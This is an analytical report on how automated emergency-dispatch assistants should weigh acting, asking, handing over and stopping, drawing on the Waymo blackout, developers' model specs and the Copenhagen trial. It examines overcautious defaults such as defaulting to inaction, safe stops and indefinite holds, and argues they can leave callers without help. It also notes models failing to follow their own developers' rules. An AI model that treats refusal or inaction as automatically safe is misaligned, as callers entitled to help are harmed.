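Handing over is worthwhile only if the human makes a separate judgment. A dispatcher who simply accepts the assistant's rating only adds delay. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that people should not let an AI system's output replace their own reasons, even if the system is usually more accurate than human experts. One reason is that AI systems lack the hesitation and visible reasoning that help people notice when a human expert is outside their expertise. The argument for replacement is that mixing in a weaker judgment would lower accuracy on average.

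Lange's alternative is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the person has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

A case unlike the assistant's training data usually meets the first condition. When handing over such a case, the assistant should therefore tell the dispatcher why it flagged the call, and the dispatcher should give its urgency rating little weight. On routine calls, however, a handover may make the outcome worse if the assistant has a proven record of missing fewer emergencies than the dispatcher.

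### The value of one more question

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the system does and the expected gain is greater than the harm from the delay. If a call has a 0.5% chance of being an emergency and the queue is twenty minutes, the best option without asking a question is to hand over, with an expected loss of 3.7.

Suppose the assistant first spends ten seconds asking the question about powered equipment. Of callers with a true emergency, 95% say yes, as do 5% of the rest. A yes raises the probability of an emergency to 8.7%, high enough to send help, and a no lowers it to 0.03%, low enough to treat the call as routine. The expected loss falls to about 0.8, including the harm from the ten-second delay. With a one-minute queue, the question reduces the expected loss far less, from 0.85 to 0.74, because a dispatcher would soon sort out most of these calls anyway.

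Asking a question before sending an ambulance sometimes only delays it, because either answer would justify sending one. If the probability of an emergency is already 30% and the queue is twenty minutes, an answer of "no" would still leave the probability at 2.2%, above the 1.4% needed to send an ambulance.

### Sending help and asking at the same time

The assistant can act provisionally by sending the ambulance while it questions the caller. Suppose an ambulance recalled early does 2 units of harm instead of 10, and the caller's answer will settle whether the emergency is real. If a frightened caller needs two minutes to answer, waiting does 60 units of harm in every true emergency, while sending first does 2 in every false one. Sending first is then better when p, the probability of a true emergency, is above 2/62, or about 3%. If the caller can answer in ten seconds, waiting does only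 5 units of harm and the threshold rises to about 29%.

Acting first also protects callers who can't answer questions. In the Cummins case, the caller gave an address and hung up, so there was nobody to ask for more details.

These advantages depend on someone reviewing the case while the ambulance can still be recalled easily. With a twenty-minute queue, the ambulance may well arrive before a dispatcher looks at the call, which makes the decision to send it final in practice. The service also has to tell the caller about a recall, or she will wait for an ambulance that isn't coming, as the Odie family did.

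In a 1974 paper on the development of natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage when better information may arrive later, because that information can no longer be used. In an emergency this can be a reason to act, although people often take it as a reason to wait. A person without oxygen may suffer brain damage within minutes, so waiting can be the irreversible choice, and sending an ambulance leaves more options open than keeping the caller on hold.

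Some actions are hard to undo, such as telling a caller to move an injured person or take a medicine. If a wrong instruction could do harm of 500, with M still at 1000, the threshold for giving it would be about 33%, compared with 1% for sending an ambulance. A single confidence threshold for all the assistant's actions would be too high for sending help, too low for medical instructions, or both.

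### When the probability is a guess

Unprecedented cases are where p is least trustworthy, since neither past records nor the model's own confidence is a reliable guide to it.

Supporters of the expected-cost rule reply that the system has to do something, and that any choice implies a view about p. With the costs above and no human available, logging a call as routine makes sense only if the chance of an emergency is below 1%. It's better to write that number down, where people can dispute it, than to leave it hidden in the software. I think this argument is right but incomplete, because a precise-looking estimate can also discourage people from disputing it.

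A *worst-case rule* ignores p and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With a one-minute queue, the worst-case loss is 1000 if the system treats the call as routine, an expected 130 if it hands the call over, and 10 if it sends help. The rule would therefore send an ambulance to every caller, including those with noise complaints. When only one ambulance is free, the rule no longer favors either responding or not responding, because sending that ambulance to a false alarm could lead to a death somewhere else.

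Precaution has a similar problem. Under a well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. That supports sending help to the blackout address, but a cautious official could also cite uncertainty about the software as a reason to forbid it from sending anyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that when every option carries serious risks, a strong precautionary principle rules out all of them, including doing nothing.

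The worst-case test is more workable when applied only to credible values of p. Suppose the system's designers can say only that p is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected loss could then be as high as 50 for treating the call as routine and about 10 for responding. With a one-minute wait, the expected loss from handing over could reach about 7, which makes handing over the safest choice. With a twenty-minute wait, it could reach about 35, so the system should respond.

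Errors in M and F matter as much as errors in p. If M is ten times higher than estimated, the threshold for responding falls from 1% to 0.1%. If F is ten times higher, because ambulances are scarce, the threshold rises to about 9%. A threshold that suits an ordinary day could be badly wrong during a storm, so the software needs current data on how many crews are free. Setting M and F also means deciding how much risk one resident should bear for the sake of another, and the public body that runs the service should make that decision, not its software supplier.

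### Conditions that no score can override

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a stricter test before software acts, called a Right-to-Act protocol. Designers list the conditions that an action must meet, such as sufficient evidence, proper authority or reversibility, and the system may act only if all of them hold. If any condition fails, however strong the evidence for the others, the system must defer, escalate or ask for more information.

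Lavi's example is a platform whose AI proposes to disable a user's account. Automated systems have flagged the account repeatedly, it resembles known abusers' accounts, its history is suspicious, and the model is highly confident. A weighted score of these signals passes the threshold. But nobody has checked the context, and the user may be the victim of a hacked device or a campaign of false reports. Under the protocol, that missing check is enough to stop the AI from disabling the account.

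Lavi also proves that a weighted score cannot guarantee that a required condition holds, because high values on other factors can push the total over the threshold. The proof is correct, but its conclusion is nearly true by definition. Lavi allows for an exception when a designer sets the threshold so high that only a perfect score passes, which turns the score into a hard rule.

The protocol suits actions that take something away from a person, such as closing an account or stopping a benefit. It is much less suitable for sending help, because there is rarely "sufficient context" in the first minute of an emergency call. Lavi calls non-action a valid outcome and does not weigh any harm from it. That is reasonable when the alternative is suspending an account, but not when someone is running out of oxygen.

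Designers could partly fix this by setting conditions that must hold before the assistant can end a call. Lavi's list of decisions to check includes medical routing, and the assistant made a routing decision when it sent the woman to the electricity company. If one condition had been "nobody at the address is in danger," the assistant would have had to ask about that before sending her there. However, strict conditions on every option can leave the system with no permitted option, whereas the expected-cost rule always selects one. A service that uses strict conditions therefore needs at least one option that is always open, such as staying on the line while alerting a human.

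### Whether inaction needs a justification

An opposing view is that inaction needs the same justification as action. If the assistant must record why it sent an ambulance, it should also have to record why it did not. The expected-cost rule treats the two alike because it puts M and F on the same scale. The usual objection is that nobody could justify each of the countless things they fail to do at any moment. That objection is weaker for a dispatch center, which has to account only for the people who asked it for help.

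Others hold that machines should never take certain decisions, however accurate they become. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not be given tasks that call for wisdom or compassion. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation reflects a related concern by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A human decision-maker can be held responsible and can listen to a plea about circumstances that a standard form doesn't cover.

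A ban on software deciding alone works well when a human is available within a minute, but a caller who waits thirty minutes has to rely on whatever the software does in the meantime. A narrower ban would cover only decisions against the person, such as ending a call, denying help or stopping a payment, and would leave the software free to send help. This seems the better starting point for a service with a duty to serve, although it doesn't settle who goes without help when there are too few crews.

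### Doing harm and allowing it

These disagreements partly reflect an old moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. On that view, an assistant that gives a harmful instruction does something worse than one that fails to send help, even if the injuries are the same.

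James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with a pair of cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the other, a man intends to do the same, but finds the child slipping under the water and watches without helping. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. Critics reply that both men have the same terrible motive, which could hide a difference that matters in other cases.

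The expected-cost rule can include this distinction as a weight, w, on harm that the system causes by acting. The threshold becomes wF / (wF + M). If w is 10, the threshold in the ambulance example rises from 1% to about 9%, so the system would ignore many more real emergencies. But there is little reason to apply the weight in that example, because the main harm from a needless ambulance is that somebody else waits longer, which is also harm the service allows rather than causes. The weight is easier to justify for medical instructions, which can injure the caller directly.

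Accepting a duty to help weakens the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In 1902 an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper named Pittwood of manslaughter after he left a level-crossing gate open and a train hit a cart, killing a man. Closing the gate was his job, and people relied on him to do it. A stranger who saw the open gate and walked past would probably have committed no crime. A dispatch center is in the same position as the gatekeeper, so it can't excuse a missed emergency by saying it did nothing.

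The duty to help does not completely erase the distinction between killing and letting die. A lifeguard must try to save every swimmer but may not drown one to reach another. Recalling an ambulance falls somewhere between failing to save someone and killing them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that people who withdraw aid they are still providing often let someone die rather than kill them. But if the caller gave up other ways of getting help because the service promised an ambulance, the service has made her position worse.

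A software threshold also differs from one dispatcher's lapse because whoever sets it decides in advance, for thousands of callers, which kinds of risk will go unanswered. It is hard to describe that choice as merely allowing harm.

### What developers' rules say

When a public service builds an assistant on a general-purpose model, the assistant inherits the behavior that the model's developer trained into it. Three large developers have published rules for that behavior, and none wrote them mainly for emergency services.

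Anthropic guides its Claude models mostly with broad principles because specific rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations," but it absolutely prohibits some especially high-stakes behavior. Its constitution, which sets out these principles, puts human oversight of AI first (Fortune, 2026). The version published in January 2026 also says that refusing is never automatically safe. Whatever restrictions a business adds, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk.

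That minimum would have helped the woman in the blackout, because telling her to hang up and call 911 is far better than giving her the electricity company's number. It achieves little on the 911 line, where the caller has already reached the emergency service.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users can override them. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict. This is coherent because root rules are mostly prohibitions, and a model that does nothing breaks no prohibition. However, a duty to serve requires action, so the same default would breach it. The same edition promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in OpenAI's own products, but only encourages outside developers to provide it.

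The 2025 edition also gives those developers broad latitude, on the theory that any who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market." That theory is reasonable for shopping assistants but fails for a county emergency line or a benefits office, which has no competitors. The public body running such a service therefore has to write the duty to serve into its own instructions.

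OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Both principles could support asking the woman about her husband, even though she had called about the electricity.

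In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Under the new edition, the model should raise consequences a person may have overlooked but not substitute its own judgment for theirs. That fits with asking one more question when a caller can answer, but it gives less guidance when a caller has stopped speaking.

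Another root rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule matters in unprecedented emergencies because a report that every ventilator of one make has just stopped could easily look like a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects, which is clearly right for a dispatch system.

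Microsoft's draft code puts more emphasis on control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 onward. THE Journal's September 2026 report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, adds that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is a sensible defense against software that exceeds its authority. In a service with a duty to serve, however, a failed task has to trigger an alert to someone who can take over. The service can also authorize provisional actions in advance, such as sending an ambulance, so that the model can take them without breaking the rules.

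Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Those models are old, but a county could run the same kind of test on a current one, using the county's own instructions and calls like the one from the blackout.

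## When no human is free: overload and fallback actions

A longer wait for a human weakens the case for handing over a call, and an event such as a blackout can lengthen that wait within minutes by causing many people to call at once. Software that refers every uncertain case to a human then refers many at the same time, so the queue fills up when delay is most harmful to callers.

### How the queue grows

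Suppose 20 staff answer requests from a service's software, and each deals with one a minute. On an ordinary day 10 requests arrive each minute, and hardly any wait. Then a storm raises the rate to 30 a minute. The staff can handle only 20, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. If the rate then drops back to 10, the staff need another half-hour to catch up. Over the hour, the 1,200 requests that arrive wait an average of seven and a half minutes.

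If requests arrived independently of each other, a half-hour would usually bring about 300, give or take 35, and chance would essentially never produce 900. A manager who plans for busy days by adding a margin to the average is therefore prepared for random variation but not for a surge of related requests.

Real surges can easily be worse. Unfamiliar cases take longer, and if each took two minutes, the same staff would handle only 10 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests would be waiting, and the last would take another hour to reach. People who get no answer also call again, which lengthens the queue.

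Under the expected-cost rule, with the same illustrative costs as before, a call with a 3% chance of being an emergency is worth handing to a human only while the wait is below about seven minutes. In the milder surge, the wait exceeds that about 15 minutes after the storm begins. From then on, these callers' safety depends on what the software does without a human.

### The San Francisco blackout

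On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A robotaxi service is not a duty-to-serve system, because Waymo can stop taking passengers, as it did that evening, and most of them can get home another way. The case is still useful for anyone planning an emergency line because few failures to hand over to a human have such a detailed public record.

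Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant, a person at a screen elsewhere, to confirm that it can cross. The assistant sends advice but does not drive the car, which stays put until the advice arrives. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

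Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes paid robotaxi rides. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for five hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

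Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo's figure counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car, though SFCTA refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have crossed at least three-quarters of the 7,000 without a long wait.

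The driving software therefore handled most dark signals well, and the main failure was in the arrangements for the rest. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Other experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Each dark signal was a familiar problem, but Waymo had not prepared for so many at once. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so the cars tend to send the same request when they meet the same problem.

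*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes the city's own records, which show that 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis, but between about 3 and 8 p.m. dispatchers also placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. These calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo's shortage of staff was therefore taking up the time of the 911 service, which does have a duty to serve.

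A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building near Grant Avenue. The city had already told the company to keep its cars out of that area, and 21 minutes after the first message a dispatcher was still on hold. Earlier, firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to let other units through. The first crew arrived there at 2:20 p.m., long before the surge in requests that Waymo describes, so the queue does not explain all of these incidents.

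Suspending the service did not clear the streets, either. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, and reports peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused in January 2026 to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later. City supervisors questioned the company at a hearing on March 2. Waymo representative Sam Cooper told them "we did not perform well," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Cooper said Waymo had not canceled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely.

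The hearing also revealed that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put its whole fleet at more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout. If all 70 assistants had been on duty at once, each would have had about 36 cars. Waymo declined to give the actual ratio, and its January filing omits the number of requests and how long they waited. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how large a team would have been enough.

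### What has changed since

Two of Waymo's changes act directly on the queue. An internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations. Reducing requests is probably more effective than modest hiring. In the earlier example, five more staff would still leave 150 requests waiting after half an hour, but halving the requests to 15 a minute would prevent the backlog.

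But those changes only address blackouts, and the next large failure had a different cause. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars got stuck in the crowded streets. Some idled until their batteries ran out and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety crews had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote (also quoted by KQED). That month the federal road-safety regulator put Waymo and other companies on formal notice about incidents across the country (Mission Local, 2026).

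Waymo has kept expanding. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved its plans to operate in more of the state (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), after commission staff had asked how the company would protect riders during operational disruptions. A San Diego transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for the cars' safety on the road. In November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones, not because of the blackout (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

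Waymo also now withdraws its cars more readily. It paused service in San Francisco in mid-November after several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week it agreed to pause before a storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing early is sensible for a taxi fleet, but a 911 center can't do it because it is busiest during the same storm. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that pausing isn't a permanent answer for taxis either, since an emergency room technician may need one to get to the hospital.

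### Fallbacks, from the most help to the least

A service that can't turn people away needs a fallback action for its software to take when no human is free. The options below run roughly from most to least helpful to the caller.

1. *Bounded independent action.* The software decides the case within limits that people set beforehand. The county could let its assistant send an ambulance to any blacked-out address where someone depends on oxygen, up to ten ambulances a night.
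2. *Provisional action.* The case stays in the queue, but the software takes a reversible step in the meantime, such as asking a fire crew to check on the husband.
3. *Reduced service.* The center postpones its less urgent work. People with noise complaints hear that nobody will take reports until morning, and the staff who would have taken them answer other calls.
4. *Rerouting to another center.* The call goes to people elsewhere who have time to answer it.
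5. *A safe stop.* The software gives up on the case in the least harmful way it can. It tells the caller plainly that it cannot help, explains what she can do instead, and alerts a supervisor.

Independent action comes first because it is the only option that ends the wait with a decision. Its main danger is that one program can make the same mistake everywhere. If Waymo's software had misjudged one dark signal in a thousand, it would have made seven errors in that day's 7,000 crossings, which partly justifies the confirmation checks. A cap, such as ten ambulances, limits the damage from such an error, and reaching it is a reason to wake a manager.

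During a surge, provisional actions work best when they use little that other callers need, because staff facing a long queue may not have time to reverse them. Scheduling a call back in ten minutes takes almost nothing away from other callers, but reserving a hospital bed for everyone who might need one would soon fill the hospital.

A reduced service has to sort callers before it turns any away. The center has to ask whether anyone is in danger before it plays the message about calling back in the morning. Otherwise, it would turn away the woman in the blackout.

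Rerouting works well when only one center is overloaded. If two centers each have 20 staff who can handle one request a minute apiece, together they can just keep up when one center gets 30 requests a minute and the other gets 10. When the same storm brings 30 to each, they have 60 requests a minute for 40 staff, and sharing doesn't help. A distant partner is less likely to be in the same storm, but its staff may not know the area or be able to dispatch the county's ambulances. The partner also has to agree in advance, as a hospital must before it receives a transferred patient under EMTALA.

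### Why stopping can be the harmful choice

In automated driving, a safe stop is called a *minimal risk condition*. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car or its user makes this stop after an important part of the driving system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

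This is a good rule for one car on an ordinary day. A car whose sensors have failed should not keep driving, and other drivers can usually get around it once it has stopped. But the definition covers only the risk of a crash. The car in front of the ambulance was unlikely to hit anybody, yet it delayed a patient by 40 minutes. The harm increases with the number of cars, because several stopped cars can close a street that one would only narrow. On July 4 some of the stops were not stable, because the cars used up their batteries while waiting and could not move when the road cleared.

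Strictly speaking, many of the cars in the blackout had probably not reached a minimal risk condition, because they were still mid-trip and waiting for a human to answer. In one way that is worse than a planned stop, because a car making a planned stop can look for a good place, while these cars waited where they were when they requested help, often at an intersection.

California's rules now focus more on the harm autonomous cars can cause by stopping. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report each "immobilization," including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Since July 1, 2026, they have had to answer calls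 from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

However, a stop counts as an immobilization only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Over 96% of the long stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count, however long they held up traffic. Companies report stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission, but Waymo claims those reports are confidential, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject that claim.

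Leaving a caller on hold is the phone-line equivalent of stopping in traffic. It can look cautious to everyone but the caller, because the service gives no wrong advice and makes no promise it might break. A better fallback, and the kind of message the Odie family needed, would tell the woman that nobody can answer for twenty minutes and that she should take her husband to a hospital now if she can do so safely.

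### Screening duplicate calls in New Orleans

New Orleans's 911 agency has for about two years used a tool from Carbyne for one narrow task when all call-takers are busy, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*. The tool can answer only if the caller is also within about 200 meters of a crash that somebody has already reported. It then checks whether the caller means the same crash. If so, it can give information or an update. It routes anyone with a different problem to a person.

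Removing duplicate calls is a well-chosen task because a crash on a busy road can bring in dozens of calls, and dispatchers need only a few of them. If half of the 30 calls a minute in the earlier example were duplicates, removing them would leave 15 for staff who can handle 20, and no backlog would form. A mistake on one of these calls also does less harm than on most others, since help is usually on its way to the same place.

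But distance is only a rough guide to whether two people are calling about the same event. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers about 12.5 hectares (31 acres), which is several city blocks. A bystander inside it may have a heart attack, or a second car may run into the traffic stopped behind the first crash. If the caller describes this clearly, the tool should pass the call on. Calls that sound like duplicates are harder. A person who reports "a crash on the corner" may mean the second one. Another caller may have news about the first crash that changes the response, such as a child trapped in the back seat, and the tool's update could end the call before they mention it. After the news coverage, one commenter asked what the AI would do with a caller who pretends to order a pizza because it isn't safe to speak openly.

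Routing a call to a person also helps less than usual, because the tool answers only when every call-taker is busy. Someone with a separate emergency may go straight into the queue. The tool shortens that queue by removing duplicate calls, but it cannot add call-takers. One fixed question, such as "Is anyone hurt or trapped who isn't getting help yet?", would probably identify many of the calls that only sound like duplicates.

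Because its scope is narrow, the tool also does nothing in many correlated surges. For example, the people calling about a countywide blackout or a faulty ventilator model are spread over hundreds of streets.

### Shortening the wait, and what it costs

A priority queue puts the most urgent requests first. If 3 of the 30 requests a minute are urgent and staff always take those first, the urgent ones hardly wait. After half an hour of the surge, a new ordinary request would wait about 18 minutes instead of 15, a small increase. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system of this kind for operational problems, and a car in front of an ambulance should be near the top of the queue.

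The benefit depends on correct sorting. The county's assistant would have ranked the blackout call as ordinary, and the woman would have waited longer than in a queue with no priorities. Raising a request's priority as it waits gives some protection against this. Ranking also helps little when nearly every request is urgent. If 25 of the 30 requests came from people whose ventilators had stopped, the urgent requests alone would be more than 20 staff could handle, and the ordinary ones would get no answer until the surge ended.

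A service can also grant its software extra authority in advance, to take effect when someone declares an emergency, as with Waymo's blackout regions. In December, about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, which was plenty of time to declare an emergency. The decision is harder while events are unfolding, because declaring too readily removes useful checks on days when staff could have done them. Waiting for certainty is also risky. The utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and Waymo suspended its service only around the time that became clear.

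Declarations tied to a cause also miss causes that nobody has thought of. A county might have a rule for blackouts and floods but none for a faulty ventilator update. It could instead tie the extra authority to waiting time. Once the wait passes five minutes for any reason, the assistant may send help in cases it would normally hand over. A named person should be able to switch the authority off.

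Surge staffing is the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive. A team of 30 could keep up with the storm in the example, but its members would be idle two-thirds of the time on an ordinary day. Calling in 10 extra people when the queue starts to grow is cheaper. If they began work after 20 minutes, the backlog would level off at 200 and the longest wait would be about seven minutes instead of 15. This works only if somebody notices the surge early and the extra staff are trained and can get to work in a blackout. Assistants in another state would be outside the blackout, but San Francisco's supervisors were uneasy about relying on people in the Philippines to judge conditions on the city's streets.

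A California bill, SB 1246, would require robotaxi companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to CalMatters. Conklin (2026) reported in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August. The idea is sound if it also covers staffing, because a reliable connection is little use when nobody is free to answer.

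Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco asked for emergency plans and joint exercises that become more demanding as a fleet grows. For a phone line, the measure comparable to fleet size is the share of calls that software settles without a human, because all of those calls go back to the staff if the software fails.

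Software does fail, as emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen found with a model that listened to their calls. Suppose an assistant settles 20 of a center's 30 calls a minute, and 20 staff comfortably handle the other 10. If the assistant crashes, all 30 calls reach the staff, the same surge that the storm caused in the first example. If the center has cut its staff to 12 because the assistant was doing so well, they can handle only 12 calls a minute, so the backlog grows by 18 a minute. After half an hour, the last caller in the queue faces a 45-minute wait.

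A center that uses such an assistant therefore needs a way to work without it. Staff need printed question cards, a current paper list of homes with powered medical equipment, a radio channel that does not depend on the same network, and a rule about which calls to postpone. They also need regular drills, because people who have relied on software for a year may no longer be quick at the work it took over. This preparation takes money and staff time every year, mostly for outages that don't happen, and is easy to cut from a budget that the software was supposed to reduce.

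## Emergency dispatch: what call-takers do with AI advice

Even when the software is running and a dispatcher is free, the caller depends on how the dispatcher responds to the software's advice. Researchers in Copenhagen tested this in a randomized trial on live emergency calls, using software that warned dispatchers about possible cardiac arrests. Seattle now uses software from the same company to flag callers who may not need an ambulance right away.

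### From the caller's words to an ambulance

Suppose the woman in the blackout gives up on the electricity company and dials 911 because her husband has collapsed. While a dispatcher talks to her, software analyzes the call, first converting her speech to text. One wrong word can reverse the meaning, such as when "he's not breathing" becomes "he's now breathing." Such errors are more likely when the line is bad, the caller is crying, or few people in the training recordings shared her accent. The emergency itself can also cause errors. A man calling about his own stroke may slur his words, making the transcript less accurate as his condition worsens.

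Next, a model scores the call for a particular danger. The Copenhagen model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, using everything said so far. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the person soon dies without treatment. If the woman talks mostly about the power cut and the oxygen machine, her call may not resemble the cardiac arrests in the training data. A low score is also easy to misread, because it means only that the call does not sound like a cardiac arrest. A man running out of oxygen can be close to death without having one.

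An alert appears if the score crosses a threshold. In Copenhagen this took about 83 seconds on average. The caller in the Cummins case, who gave an address and hung up, would probably have been gone by then. The screen also shows no alert if the server fails, so the dispatcher may be unable to tell a server failure from a low score.

The dispatcher then has to weigh the alert, or its absence, against her own impression of the call. She can check the software's advice against her experience in a familiar emergency, but when the emergency is new to both her and the software, such as the ventilator failure, she has little basis for either trusting the advice or overruling it.

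### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019 at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. Whenever a machine-learning model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

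The model flagged 5,242 eligible calls, most of which were not cardiac arrests. The researchers excluded those, along with others such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR (chest compressions to keep blood moving). That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
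| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition, 2.6 percentage points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The alerts did not make dispatchers significantly faster either.

Yet across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognized 77.5%. It also raised far more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were right, whereas dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the calls they judged to be cardiac arrests.

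The service received 226,130 calls in that period, and the software failed to process about a quarter of them because its servers were too small. With those calls included, it could have flagged only about 64% of cardiac arrests, fewer than the dispatchers caught. Larger servers would fix this, but a center that measures accuracy only on the calls its software processed would miss the problem.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so the model's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate current products are. The dispatchers' reaction to the model is more likely to still apply.

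### Why better detection changed so little

Part of the explanation is that dispatchers who saw no alert already recognized 90.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. A rough calculation from their counts gives a plausible range from a 2-point drop to a 7-point rise. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible and would matter in a city with hundreds of cardiac arrests a year.

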